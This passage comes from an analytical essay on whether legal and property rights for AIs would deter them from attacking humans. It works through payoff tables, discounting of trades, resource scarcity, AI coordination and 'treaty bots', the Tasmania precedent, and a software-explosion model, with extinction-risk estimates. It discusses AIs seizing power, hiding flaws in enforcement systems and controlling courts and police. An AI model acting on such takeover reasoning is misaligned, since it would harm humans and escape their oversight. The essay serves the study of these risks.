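| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
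| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A treaty against attacking would not help, because the winner of a war would control the courts that were meant to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue when harmed, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Suppose each such trade gives both sides a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side will have gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

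Peace is then possible but not certain. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If peace is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 percent.

Impatience is also a bigger problem than Salib and Goldstein allow. They suggest that if later trades are valued less, peace would generally just require more of them. But if the first trade is worth 3 and each later trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. Restoring the incentive for peace would take more frequent or more valuable trades.

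Salib and Goldstein cite Jha's work on medieval ports and Jha and Shayo's experiment with Israeli voters as evidence that shared economic interests reduce conflict. But idle owners, unlike the traders in those ports, offer nothing that others couldn't seize. Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans have nothing to sell, private law rights "will generate no human safety". AIs might still buy land or energy from humans, but only until humans had sold whatever the AIs wanted.

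Whether human work keeps its value depends on which resource AIs are short of. Suppose a repair would take an AI computing time worth $50, and a human would do it for food and power worth $20. An AI that is short of chips hires the human, even if it could do the job better itself. If it is short of energy, and feeding and housing the human takes more energy than the repair, it does the job itself and has reason to take the human's energy supply. The human's advantage could disappear as factories made more chips. Salib and Goldstein also mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources AIs want if they seized power. Such a system would deliberately raise the cost of revolt, μ, but it could go off by accident.

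Assadi notes that his argument, unlike theirs, doesn't require AIs to want human labour. It does depend on AIs fearing each other.

### Factions, coordination and speed

Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody yet knows, including how many separate interests the AIs would have. Assadi's argument requires many kinds of AI at different levels of ability, so that each has something to fear from the next. The number of agents is a poor guide to the number of separate interests, because a trillion copies of one model might act as a single faction. Salib and Goldstein think trade might stop protecting humans if AIs could easily coordinate with their copies, so they oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce.

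People also disagree about how well AIs could work together. Assadi expects them to coordinate better than humans but still keep secrets and break promises. They could show each other their inner workings, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs themselves. Two sides could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one side might hide a flaw in it. Filan suspects that AIs may find ways of cooperating that humans can't understand, much as ants can't understand trade. Assadi answers that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon doesn't rob him. But Amazon is subject to courts and police it doesn't control, whereas a large AI coalition might control both.

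Better coordination among AIs wouldn't necessarily hurt humans. AIs that could make binding promises to each other might also be able to make them to humans, which would remove the commitment problem that undermined so many buyouts.

The last question is how fast AIs would overtake humans. Assadi's worst historical case is Tasmania, where British settlers met people who had been isolated for thousands of years and had far simpler technology. The settlers killed many of them and took the whole island. In the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with the surviving bands and persuaded them to leave for a smaller island, with promises that the government didn't keep. This contradicts Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no central authority. The settlers' overwhelming strength seems to explain the outcome better than any difficulty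 in negotiating.

Assadi thinks AIs will probably enter the human economy gradually and come to depend on its property laws. The main alternative is a software explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2, one doubling of effort makes the AI researchers four times as productive. The next doubling takes twice as much work but half the time, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows.

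Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that r has recently been above 1. But researchers estimated r while chips and data were also growing, and both would be limited during a rapid explosion. He therefore gives the explosion only a 5 to 10 percent chance.

When Filan asked about the risk of human extinction or slavery, Assadi gave a similar estimate of 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. His main worry is a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that outgrows the rest of the economy so quickly that it needs nothing from anyone else. Property rights would do little to restrain it, so anyone who thinks a software explosion is more likely than Assadi does should probably expect a higher risk to humans, even if AIs have property rights.
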